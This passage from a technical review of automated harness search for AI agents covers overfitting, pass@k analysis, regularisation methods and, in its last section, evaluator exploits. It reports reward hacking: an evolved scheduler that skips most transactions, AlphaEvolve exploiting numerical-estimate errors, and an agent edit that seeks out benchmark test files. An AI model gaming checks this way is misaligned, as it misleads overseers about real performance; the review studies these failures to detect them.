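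Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution is prone to severe overfitting, but their other results suggest that the search mostly failed to find a better harness in the first place. When the search and the final measurement used the same 89 tasks, the evolved harness raised the single-attempt score only from 67.6% to 69.7%, which leaves very little gain to lose on new tasks. Scores on the 45 search tasks would show whether the harness had improved on those tasks and lost the improvement on the test tasks.

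Some edits were specific to a single task, especially under harness scaling. For a task that involved compiling a verified C compiler, the agent added the exact version of a tool to install. For a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, it wrote facts about that dataset into the prompt. Such notes save time when the same task is repeated but are useless on other tasks. Under harness evolution, the edits were more general, such as a reminder to produce output before the time runs out, but a set of hard tasks stayed unsolved.

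### Games, where revising the harness did help

Wang and colleagues found clear gains when the aim was to do well on one particular game. Some of the games came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, so the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score for a level depends on the squared ratio of human actions to the agent's actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Five more games came from EdgeBench, where the agent spends 12 hours improving a program that plays a game such as NetHack.

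The researchers started from strong harnesses this time. For ARC-AGI-3, they used a stripped-down version of VISTA, a harness built for visual games. They compared a fixed harness with one that let the agent rewrite its notes and one that also let it write tools and other code.

| Benchmark and model | Fixed harness | Agent can edit memory | Agent can edit everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
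| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |
| EdgeBench games, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | – | 54.7 |
| EdgeBench games, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | – | 49.8 |

Full editing scored higher than the fixed harness on 19 of the 25 ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude and on 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The EdgeBench results are less consistent, with gains in seven of ten combinations of game and model.

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to match small symbols, which GPT-5.6 Terra misread. When the agent could edit only its notes, it was still stuck on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. With full editing, it wrote a short program to extract the exact pixels of each symbol and compare them under rotation and reflection, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

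These results are examples of specialisation. They show that changing the harness can help more than another attempt, but not that a harness works on a new game. Some tools carried over from one level to the next within a game. The ARC-AGI-3 budget counted only actions in the game, so the agent's extra reasoning and tool runs did not count towards it.

### Solving new tasks or solving the same ones more often

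A harness can raise an agent's average score by making it more reliable on tasks it already solves sometimes, or by enabling it to solve new ones. Suppose an agent solves six out of ten tasks half the time and never solves the other four, for an average of 30%. A harness that let it solve the same six every time would double the average to 60%, but the agent still couldn't solve the other four. A harness that instead let it solve two more tasks half the time, with no change on the first six, would raise the average to only 40%, but the agent could then solve eight of the tasks.

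Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first effect elicitation and the second expansion. They separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task in $c$ out of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no success. A task solved in 16 of 64 runs scores 25% at $k=1$, 69% at $k=4$ and 100% at $k=64$. The average over tasks measures reliability at $k=1$ and, at a large $k$, how many tasks the agent can solve at all.

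The researchers ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer for 20 rounds, with up to two harnesses per round, and tested the winners on separate questions. Three of the datasets involve predictions from text: diagnoses from symptoms (Symptom2Disease), criminal charges from case descriptions (LawBench) and the starting materials of chemical reactions (USPTO). The harness prepared examples from 50 to 200 labelled cases, and the search used another 30 to 50 per dataset both to give feedback and to choose the winner. The table compares the original and optimised harnesses running GPT-OSS-20B, and also shows the larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness.

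| Dataset and test questions | 1 attempt: original | Optimised | Larger model | 64 attempts: original | Optimised | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease, 212 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench, 100 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO, 100 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On unseen LawBench questions, the optimised harness scored 25 points higher than the original, and almost all of the gain came from eliciting abilities the model already had. The original harness solved 53 questions at least once in 64 attempts. The optimised one solved 49 of those and seven others, and the 49 shared questions account for 21 of the 25 points. With a single attempt, the small model beat the large one by 16 points, but it fell behind once each had 11 attempts.

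Most users still want elicitation. A law firm that runs each case once cares about the rise from 19% to 44%, and 64 attempts wouldn't help unless it could recognise the right answer. Expansion matters more when a program can check the answers, or when developers want to train a model on its own successes.

Harnesses for agents that interact with their surroundings have more room to expand. On HotpotQA, the original harness used its second search to repeat the question. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, it did not find the relevant article in any of 128 runs. The optimised harness used its second search to look up what the first had returned. It found the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122.

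Gains of this kind were uneven on hard tasks. The percentages for hard HotpotQA questions are consistent with a set of 41. On that count, the original harness would have solved 29 within 128 attempts, the two optimised harnesses 29 and 30, and a larger model 32. On hard tasks in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the percentages are consistent with the original harness solving 52 of 63 and the optimised ones solving 56 to 58. Kim and colleagues stress that no optimised harness beat the stronger model or setting on hard tasks. That is a demanding comparison, and the optimised harnesses did solve more of the hard AppWorld tasks than the original.

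They also repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions. Single-attempt accuracy on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the number solved within 128 attempts stayed the same.

### What happens on less similar tasks

Kim and colleagues then tested the text-classification harness on three new datasets, giving it labelled examples from each. With one attempt, it scored slightly higher than the original harness on two of the datasets, but this advantage disappeared with two attempts. With 64 attempts, it scored 6 to 11 points lower than the original on all three.

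One reason, visible in the code, is that the harness chooses a prompt template based on the number and length of the possible labels. If there are at least 30 short labels, it uses a template that allows several answers. That suits LawBench, where one case can involve several charges. But the harness used the same template for Banking77, a set of customer queries that each have exactly one label. For a query about a new card for someone living in the United States, it returned both "order physical card" and "country support", when only the second was right. The rule encodes a fact about one of the three datasets used in the search, though it looks general because it names no dataset.

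#### The LongCat harness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, measured transfer in steps. Their benchmark has 36 long research and engineering tasks in four families, each scored from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the Claude Code harness for the model LongCat-2.0 over four rounds, using only three tasks, all from the system-optimisation family. The researchers then froze the harness and ran it on all the remaining tasks, three times each.

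| Where the harness ran | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used in the search | +0.12 |
| Other system-optimisation tasks, same model | +0.06 |
| System-optimisation tasks with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Other families of task | no clear gain |

Half the gain carried over to new tasks of the same family, which is a good result for a search on three tasks. The changes were broad and had the agent find out what the scoring program rewards, try a larger change when progress stalled, and restore the best version before finishing. When prompted about stalled progress on one task, the agent switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

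The gain with GPT-5.5 is too small to be strong evidence that the search helped. When Li and colleagues replaced Claude Code with each of two other ready-made harnesses on the full benchmark, GPT-5.5's average rose by 0.014 and 0.019 without any search.

#### Agents that see and move

*EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses for agents that navigate rooms or control a robot arm in a simulator. It split each set of episodes into a search half and a held-out half, ran ten rounds, and accepted a new harness only if it did better on the search half. The proposer never saw the held-out episodes or scores.

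| Task and model | Search half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, Qwen3.5-9B | 50.0% → 63.0% | 48.7% → 56.7% |
| Navigation, Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% → 67.3% | 66.0% → 75.3% |
| Manipulation, Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7% → 18.3% | 10.7% → 21.0% |
| Manipulation, Qwen3.8-27B | 23.9% → 44.2% | 26.4% → 39.4% |

Each held-out figure uses the best held-out score from any round, chosen separately for each type of task, so it can overstate transfer. The navigation scores move in steps of one in 60. If ten harnesses were all as good as the original and each had 60 independent attempts, the best would beat the original by about 10 points on average. The effect is smaller for related harnesses, but selection alone could still explain much of the 8- and 9-point gains in navigation. It explains less of the 13-point gain in the last row. Lee and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the candidates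 achieved, not estimates for a harness chosen on the search half.

They also report that in several runs, the search score held steady or improved in later rounds while the held-out score levelled off or fell, as one would expect from overfitting. The size of the effect is unknown because their graphs plot the best score so far, which can't go down.

Some changes in behaviour appeared on held-out episodes. In navigation, the share of valid actions immediately after a blocked move rose from about 44% to 68%. But some rules suited only one kind of task. Stepping sideways after a blocked move helped in basic navigation, but on a longer route it repeatedly steered the agent into nearby obstacles.

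### Why the results differ

The table puts the main results side by side, with the tasks behind each.

| Harness | Search and selection tasks | Test tasks | Starting point | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI agent | puzzles in two sets | new puzzles | one model call | 32.5% → 89.5% |
| Bleve skills, Haiku 4.5 | tasks in one repository | new tasks in that repository | a working coding agent | 79.3% → 98.3% |
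| LawBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 50 cases for both | 100 | prompt with examples | 18.9% → 44.0% |
| LongCat | 3, no separate selection set | other tasks in the family | Claude Code | +0.06 out of 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45 and 10 | 34 | agent with a shell | 63.2% → 63.2% |

The starting harness explains a good part of the contrast between ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench. The ARC-AGI seed lacked a cycle of writing a program, running it and fixing it, which was the most valuable thing the search discovered. The Terminal-Bench seed was minimal, but its agent had a shell and could do all of this from the start. A large gain over a very simple seed is real, though part of it may only recover what a competent engineer would have built first.

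Wang and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for improvement, because the remaining failures may come from the limits of the models. Their results only partly support this. With the seed harness, the models solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt and 82.0% within five. A harness that made them more consistent could therefore have gained up to 14 points without solving any task that the models couldn't already solve within five attempts. The same gap was larger on LawBench, from 19% to 53%, and the search closed most of it.

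A better explanation may be how much the failures have in common. One change to the way a harness presents examples can correct many LawBench answers, because every question has the same form. Terminal-Bench failures have separate causes, such as the wrong tool version in one task and a damaged log file in another, so a fix learned on 45 tasks seldom applies to the other 34. The Bleve tasks share a codebase, and the LongCat gain disappeared when the tasks no longer belonged to one family. Kernels and circle packings differed in the same way when optimize_anything searched several problems together. No one has tested this directly by holding the harness and model constant while varying the similarity of the tasks.

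Shah and Kathrotia describe how to check in advance whether the harness is the problem. If the model's reasoning contains the right fix but a tool rejects its edit, or if the model solves the task on some attempts, the harness is probably at fault. If the tools work and every attempt fails on the substance of the task, a new harness is unlikely to help. They also report that moderately capable models tend to gain the most, because weak models don't follow the added guidance and the strongest ones need it only on long, complex problems. This fits Haiku gaining more than Sonnet on Bleve, although Sonnet had only 5 points left to gain.

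The number of test tasks is a more serious limit than the number of search tasks. Searching on 50 cases was enough for LawBench, and searching on three produced some transfer for LongCat. But if two harnesses get different results on a fifth of the test tasks, detecting a true gain of 5 points with 80% probability takes about 600 tasks with one attempt at each, and Terminal-Bench has 89 in total.

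## Search rules meant to make harness changes carry over

Changes found by a harness search may not carry over, for at least three reasons. The proposer may copy content from the search tasks, such as an answer or a file path. An edit may be selected because its trials happened to go well. Or the harness may accumulate instructions and extra steps that use tokens on every task but help on only a few. Several methods published in 2026 add rules to the search to prevent these failures.

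*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that, across 16 settings of Meta-Harness, choosing the winner on separate validation tasks improved transfer in some settings but did not reliably prevent overfitting. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks, the evolved harnesses gained nearly as much on test tasks as on search tasks, yet on average 89% of the gain came from overfitting. The harnesses could hard-code recipes that exploit how the benchmark builds its tasks, and the most extreme ones stopped calling the language model at all. New examples from the same source can't expose this kind of overfitting.

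### RRSI's six rules

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, a September paper from Google and three universities, borrow regularisation from machine learning to discourage needless complexity. Their proposer may edit any part of the harness, but six rules restrict how it makes changes and which ones the search keeps:

1. The proposer may combine only a few separate edits in one candidate, and the limit shrinks to one by the end. This restrains complexity and makes it easier to tell which edit changed the score.
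2. The proposer sees a record of every tested edit, including the rejected ones, with its effect on score and cost. This reduces the influence of noise, since testing a failed idea again gives it another chance to get lucky.
3. A critic reads each candidate's changed code before the search scores it, and rejects task names, answers and other material specific to the benchmark. This targets copied content.
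4. A candidate's score may not fall below the best score so far by more than a noise band. This stops the harness from getting steadily worse through small losses that each look like chance.
5. A candidate that uses more tokens must justify them with a higher score, which limits complexity.
6. The search tells the proposer to remove parts of the harness that have brought no gain for four or five rounds. This also limits complexity.

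For the first rule, the limit in round $t$ of a search with $T$ rounds is

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min})\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

rounded to a whole number. With a maximum of 4 and a minimum of 1, the value before rounding is 4 at the start, 2.5 halfway through and close to 1 at the end. Early candidates can therefore combine changes that only work together. The drawback is that every edit in a candidate gets that candidate's score in the record, so a useless edit can share the credit for a good one until later rounds test edits singly.

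To set the noise band, the researchers ran the unchanged harness repeatedly and measured how much its scores differed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with two trials on each of the 89 tasks, the band was 3 solved trials out of 178. This is fairly narrow, because if 3 is the typical difference between two runs, an edit with no effect would still gain more than 3 trials about one time in six. A search tests dozens of candidates, so some ineffective edits could exceed the band by chance.

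### One acceptance decision

Suppose the ticket company now wants an agent that resolves tickets by itself. It runs each harness twice on 100 tickets, which gives 200 trials per harness. The current harness solved 130 trials, an earlier one solved 131, and the noise band is 3 trials. The lowest acceptable score is 128, which is the earlier harness's 131 minus the noise band.

If the gain $\Delta S$ is larger than the noise band, RRSI accepts a relative increase in tokens $\Delta C$ only when

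$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S.$$

The company sets $\beta_0$ to 0.10 and $\beta_1$ to 50. Each additional solved trial raises the score by 0.005, so it pays for 25% more tokens on top of the basic 10%. RRSI usually tests two candidates per round, but four show the possible outcomes better:

| Candidate | Solved | Tokens | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks its work before finishing | 136 | +60% | admissible: a gain of 6 allows up to +160% |
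| B: longer instructions | 133 | +20% | rejected: a gain of 3 is within the band, and it costs more |
| C: shorter tool outputs | 129 | −15% | admissible: the loss is within the band, and it saves tokens |
| D: fewer steps per ticket | 127 | −30% | rejected: below 128 |

A becomes the new harness because it has the highest score of the admissible candidates. Without A, the company would switch to C, but the minimum would stay at 128 because it depends on the best score ever reached. B could still have qualified by introducing a kind of component, such as a memory or a subagent, that no accepted edit had used before. This bonus encourages exploration, but it works against the aim of keeping the harness simple.

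In the real coding search, the rule rejected an edit that solved three more trials with 26% more tokens, for the same reason it rejected B. The cost formula alone would have allowed 85% more tokens, so the noise band caused the rejection. The rule admitted another candidate that solved seven more trials with 130% more tokens. Letting the agent more than double its token use for a gain of 4 points is generous, and the researchers chose the allowance partly to admit this candidate.

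### What RRSI gained

In the most detailed comparison, five harness-search methods, including TTHE and HarnessX, had the same starting harness and the same number of candidates. Each searched with Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. Xia and colleagues then ran the final harnesses on 40 new Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work.

| Method | Harvey LAB, search | Harvey LAB, new tasks | JobBench | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Average of the last three |
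|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 37.1 | 49.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 33.1 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 35.2 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 36.3 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 40.7 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 43.6 |

RRSI gained the least on the search tasks and the most on the three other benchmarks. Its harness improved more on the benchmarks it never saw because the starting harness already scored 89.4 on Harvey LAB and had little room to improve there. As a share of the points the starting harness missed, RRSI gained about 10% on the search tasks and 7% on the other benchmarks, while Meta-Harness gained 34% on the search tasks and less than 2% on the others.

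RRSI did better than Meta-Harness when the kind of task changed, but only tied with it on new legal tasks. A law firm that plans to use the agent on the same kind of work would get no better results from RRSI, though it would use fewer tokens.

The final harnesses suggest why. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that restated how Harvey LAB grades documents. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions, about 1,000 of which apply only to documents with tracked changes. Neither harness named any particular task, so a search for task names would have found nothing. RRSI accepted only four edits from 32 scored candidates. These edits make the agent reread its finished file and look for gaps, such as a figure from the source documents that is missing from the output.

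The researchers also ran RRSI in two other fields. After a search on Terminal-Bench, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 82.0 to 83.8. After a search on engineering design tasks, the score on Frontier-Eng, another engineering benchmark, rose from 17.7 to 22.0. Simulators grade the engineering tasks, so the agent can't have gained by writing in a style that a judging model likes. But the Frontier-Eng gain is worth only about two gold medals across 47 tasks. When the researchers repeated every search, the results were similar, with an average of 43.7 on the three professional benchmarks compared with 43.6 the first time.

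#### Removing the rules

The researchers also ran the legal search without the rules on proposals, without the rules on acceptance, and without either.

| Search | Search score | Average on other benchmarks | Million tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No rules | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Acceptance rules only | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Proposal rules only | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
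| All rules | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Both groups of rules helped, and the acceptance rules accounted for most of the token savings. The experiment didn't test the six rules individually, so the contribution of each is unknown. In the coding search, the critic may have mattered least. It rejected only one of 38 candidates, because the edit changed a different component from the one declared. It found no copied content to remove, so the gains must have come from the other rules or from proposals that were already free of it.

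RRSI's harness still uses 55% more tokens than the starting harness, so part of the gain may come from extra computation, as with the earlier harness searches.

### Rejecting edits that break solved tasks

A company that improves its agent once will probably want to do so again when new kinds of task arrive. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested what happens to the first round's gains, using hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and an agent running GPT-5.5. Each optimisation method first had 200 runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested each resulting agent on those 12 tasks plus 10 new ones, and gave each method another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22.

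One of the three methods, RELAI-VCL, belongs to the researchers' employer. It rejects any edit that improves results on the target tasks by breaking tasks the agent could already solve. RELAI-VCL could edit both the prompt and the code, while GEPA could edit only the prompt and Meta-Harness edited the code.

The paper reports percentages, which are easy to convert to counts because each task had two trials. The column for new tasks is the second column minus the first.

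| Agent | 12 searched tasks | All 22, before the second search | 10 new tasks | All 22, after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 of 24 | 25 of 44 | 10 of 20 | – |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 24 of 44 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 30 of 44 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 32 of 44 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that GEPA overfitted, because it scored 54.5% on the 22 tasks, below the baseline's 56.8%. That is a difference of one trial in 44. On the 10 new tasks alone, GEPA was three trials behind, which is still weak evidence.

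The prompt itself is better evidence. It grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first search and 195 after the second, and much of the new text was lessons for particular tasks. One named a web-server task and gave the folder where its file should go. Such lessons are copied content and lengthen the prompt for every other task.

The subtraction also changes the ranking. On the new tasks, Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL, so RELAI-VCL's lead before the second search came from the tasks it had already been optimised on. Meta-Harness then fell from 30 to 26 because every candidate in its second search was worse than the existing agent, but the procedure replaced the agent anyway. Keeping the old agent when nothing beats it, as *HERO* did, would have prevented this drop.

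The no-regression rule mainly guards against noise and side effects, since an edit that damages other tasks can't be accepted on the strength of a few lucky trials. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi also suggest that it filters out narrow shortcuts, but this is less certain, because a lesson about one named task usually doesn't affect the others and would pass. RELAI-VCL's edits were more general, but one of them makes the agent look for the files that will check its work. The second version searches the folder where Terminal-Bench keeps its tests. If the agent could read such files, part of the gain would depend on them and would disappear where they don't exist.

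The rule can also reject good edits. Suppose an agent solves each of ten tasks 90% of the time. An edit that changes nothing has only a 35% chance of solving all ten in one attempt each, so a strict rule based on single attempts would reject it 65% of the time. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that all sixteen evolved agents solved some tasks that had been out of reach but lost the ability to solve some others. When they replayed the searches' decisions about which candidates to keep, stricter rules sometimes discarded useful alternatives.

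### Searching on several benchmarks at once

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, September 2026) drew each batch of tasks from five benchmarks, mainly to discourage benchmark-specific content in the harness. A trick that suits only one benchmark is less attractive if the next batch comes from all five. The search started from a 49-line harness and ran for five rounds, each with 12 new tasks from each benchmark. The benchmarks covered terminal work, phone apps, financial documents, banking conversations and software bugs. The same model solved the tasks and then rewrote the harness.

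No task came up twice, so notes about a particular task were no use later. To limit complexity, Xu capped the number of new lines at 500 in the first round and reduced the cap along a cosine curve to 100 in the last. In an earlier run without a cap, the code had grown to 1,210 lines.

The search accepted any edit that stayed within the cap and ran without errors, without comparing the scores of the old and new harness. This removes the usual selection bias, because the search can't favour an edit that scored well by chance, but it also means nothing stops a harmful edit. The table shows average scores on new tasks from the five benchmarks. The ready-made harness is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

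| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Ready-made harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's loss shows what can go wrong without a score check. In the first round, Luna added code that shortened long conversation histories and could delete the user's request. Without the request, the agent kept inspecting its surroundings. Luna treated this as pointless repetition and cut the history further over the next three rounds, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. RRSI's minimum score would probably have stopped this early.

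Xu also tested the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average score rose by 12.5 points, but nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The starting harness passed the full output of every command to the model, which exceeded the model's input limit on 65 of the 100 tasks. The evolved harness shortened long outputs and answered 57 of those 65 correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Shortening long outputs is a basic feature that any production harness already has, so the gain from adding it depends on how often the starting harness fails without it.

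There is little evidence that mixing benchmarks made the changes general. In exploratory runs, Xu searched on GAIA2, the phone-app benchmark, both alone and mixed with Terminal-Bench. With 24 tasks per round, the harness from the GAIA2-only search scored 54 on new GAIA2 tasks, up from 44 for the starting harness. Harnesses from four mixed searches scored between 41 and 45. The mixed searches had only half as many GAIA2 runs, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to them.

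Batch size may matter more. With 12 GAIA2 tasks per round, the proposer copied the text and answers of training tasks into the code. The training score reached 55 with 12 tasks per round and 48 with 24, but the score on new tasks was 47 with 12 and 54 with 24. Repeats of one setting differed by up to 13 points on this benchmark, so the copied answers are stronger evidence of overfitting than the scores.

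Mixing in old tasks also protects only what those tasks cover. Xu continued the GPT-5.6 Sol search on a sixth benchmark and included 20 previously solved tasks in each round. The last edit made the agent stop as soon as it had messaged the user, but in one category of GAIA2 tasks, the situation changes after that message and the agent has to keep working. The last batch of old tasks happened to include none from that category, and the number solved in it fell from 8 of 20 to none.

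### Searching outside the reported benchmarks

*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) kept the search and the final test further apart. People built 2,000 new tasks from public sources such as GitHub and Kaggle, using the benchmarks only to choose which categories to cover. The researchers then removed tasks that closely resembled benchmark items. Each search used 120 of the new tasks. The proposer therefore couldn't copy from the reported benchmarks, but it could still copy from the 120 search tasks, so the method has further rules.

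ModularRSI splits the harness into five modules: the main loop, tool use, the handling of terminal output, the conversation history and the decision to stop. It improves each one separately and then combines them. For each task, the model compares a successful run with a failed one. In one case, the instructions for converting a sales program required the agent to drop rows without a category, but the old code kept them. The successful run followed the instructions and the failed one followed the old code. This led to a general change to the harness, which now shows the agent a checklist of the task's requirements.

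To reduce the influence of noise, the system counts how many tasks support each proposed change and works on the ten changes with the most support. A reviewer checks each change for copied content without seeing the scores, and rejects task names, task-specific files and constants tuned to one task. To limit complexity, the system merges overlapping functions and activates only those relevant to the current task.

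With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the harness that evolved on terminal tasks raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.6% to 52.4%, or from 127 to 140 solved trials out of 267. It also raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4% to 75.8%, although the search had used no tasks of that type. Without further changes, the harness raised Terminal-Bench accuracy by 2 to 3 points with two other models.

The 95% confidence interval for the main gain of 4.9 points runs from 3.4 to 9.4. The resampling method that the paper describes should give an interval roughly centred on the gain. This one isn't, so it is a poor guide to the uncertainty. Several of RRSI's intervals are lopsided in the same way. If all trials were independent, the difference between two equally good harnesses would have a standard deviation of about 12 trials. The true standard deviation is lower, but a gain of 13 trials, though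 encouraging, is still far from conclusive.

Given the same search tasks, Meta-Harness solved 132 trials and Agentic Harness Engineering solved 133. Both gained a little, unlike the harness search on Terminal-Bench's own tasks in the previous section. The comparison may understate Meta-Harness's performance, because Wu and colleagues tested the last harness from each search instead of the highest-scoring one.

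Removing parts of ModularRSI gave these results on Terminal-Bench:

| Version | Solved trials of 267 |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 127 |
| Full method | 140 |
| No comparison of successful and failed runs | 135 |
| No merging or selection of functions | 133 |
| No checks on changes | 129 |
| All modules improved together | 118 |
| Whole harness edited without modules | 124 |

The differences among the middle rows are small enough to be chance. The gap between improving the modules separately and together is larger, at 22 trials, which suggests working on one module at a time helped. The checks include both tests for broken code and the review for copied content, so the drop to 129 doesn't show which of them the method needs.

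The later *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a change is general. It evolves rules that advise the agent in particular situations and replays each rule on other tasks, keeping it only if it intervenes selectively and bases its corrections on evidence from the current task. Using 300 recorded runs from outside the test benchmarks, the method improved strong agents on several of those benchmarks. If the other tasks come from a benchmark with different grading, the replay can catch a rule that a reviewer would accept because it names no task, such as Meta-Harness's summary of how Harvey LAB grades documents.

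## Programs that exploit the evaluator

Suppose the ticket company's evaluator counts an answer as right if the correct department appears anywhere in the output. A prompt that makes the model list all five departments would score 100% on the search, selection and test sets, and on next month's tickets. Its generalisation gap would be zero, but it would be useless because it never picks a single department.

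A test set catches memorised examples and lucky scores because neither carries over to new examples. But a flaw in the evaluator affects the new examples too if the same program marks them. Testing on more tickets can't expose the flaw, so the company needs a different way to check the answers. Some exploits are ordinary bugs, with no intent to cheat, that remain because the search keeps whatever scores highest.

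### A scheduler that skipped nearly all its work

One of the tasks that Oved and colleagues gave to three evolutionary systems was to order transactions so that they finish as early as possible. If $M$ is the makespan, the time needed to finish the schedule, the score is

$$\frac{10^6}{1+M}.$$

Each program handles three workloads of 100 transactions. The evaluator checked that a schedule was a proper ordering of the transactions it contained, but did not count them. A program could therefore leave some out, finish sooner and still pass.

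| System | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Its score was over four times any earlier result, which would make most people look at the code. OpenEvolve's program is more worrying in practice, because its score was only 13% above EvoX's, which looks like a real improvement. It completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. Both programs would probably score just as well on new workloads, because the evaluator wouldn't count the transactions in those either.

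The exploit also distorted the comparison of average scores per run. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX with 4,255 and OpenEvolve with 4,229, but two of its 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. Oved and colleagues kept all these programs in their main results so that the scores stayed comparable with earlier work, and they describe the flaw in an appendix.

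#### Why more searching finds more exploits

If two runs in 40 find the trick, a single run has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one run finds it rises to 14% with three independent runs and 87% with 40. As with the buggy Kaggle scripts, one program that uses the trick is enough to win, and an evolutionary search will also use that program as a parent for new ones.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs in which agents optimised code against public tasks and the researchers also scored it on hidden ones. The share of runs that gained on the public tasks but not on the hidden ones rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers call all of these runs reward hacking, but their definition includes ordinary overfitting and misses exploits that work equally well on the hidden tasks. The figures are therefore only a rough guide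 to how common evaluator exploits are.

### Bugs and loopholes in scoring code

The Kaggle agent mentioned earlier got its perfect score because of a bug in how its script handled labels. The competition asked entrants to predict which of two chatbots' answers a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. Entries were scored by log loss, for which 0 is perfect. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, the agent's script stored the outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function up for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 for any predictions, without an error message, and would have done the same on new data. A comment in the script shows that the agent expected numbers, so this was probably a mistake.

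Mathematical searches have exploited subtler loopholes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a problem about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, where the score has a proven upper limit of 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in these estimates to score above the limit.

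An estimate of the area under a curve can be wrong if it relies on a fixed set of sample points. For example, the function $\sin^2(100\pi x)$ is zero at every multiple of 0.01, so a program that samples it only at those points will estimate the area between 0 and 1 as zero, when it is one half. An evaluator has the same weakness if it checks a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, only at selected points.

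For several related problems, the researchers allowed only step functions with fixed step widths, which prevents hidden behaviour between the sample points. AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds on all of those problems. The researchers say they would use the same restriction if they returned to the overlap problem, the first they had tried.

For the uncertainty inequality, the researchers used a fast verifier with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, and a slower one with exact fractions. The theorem's limit of 0.411 also showed that the scores were wrong before anyone had found the reason. Many engineering tasks have no such limit to check scores against.

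### Sakana AI's GPU kernels

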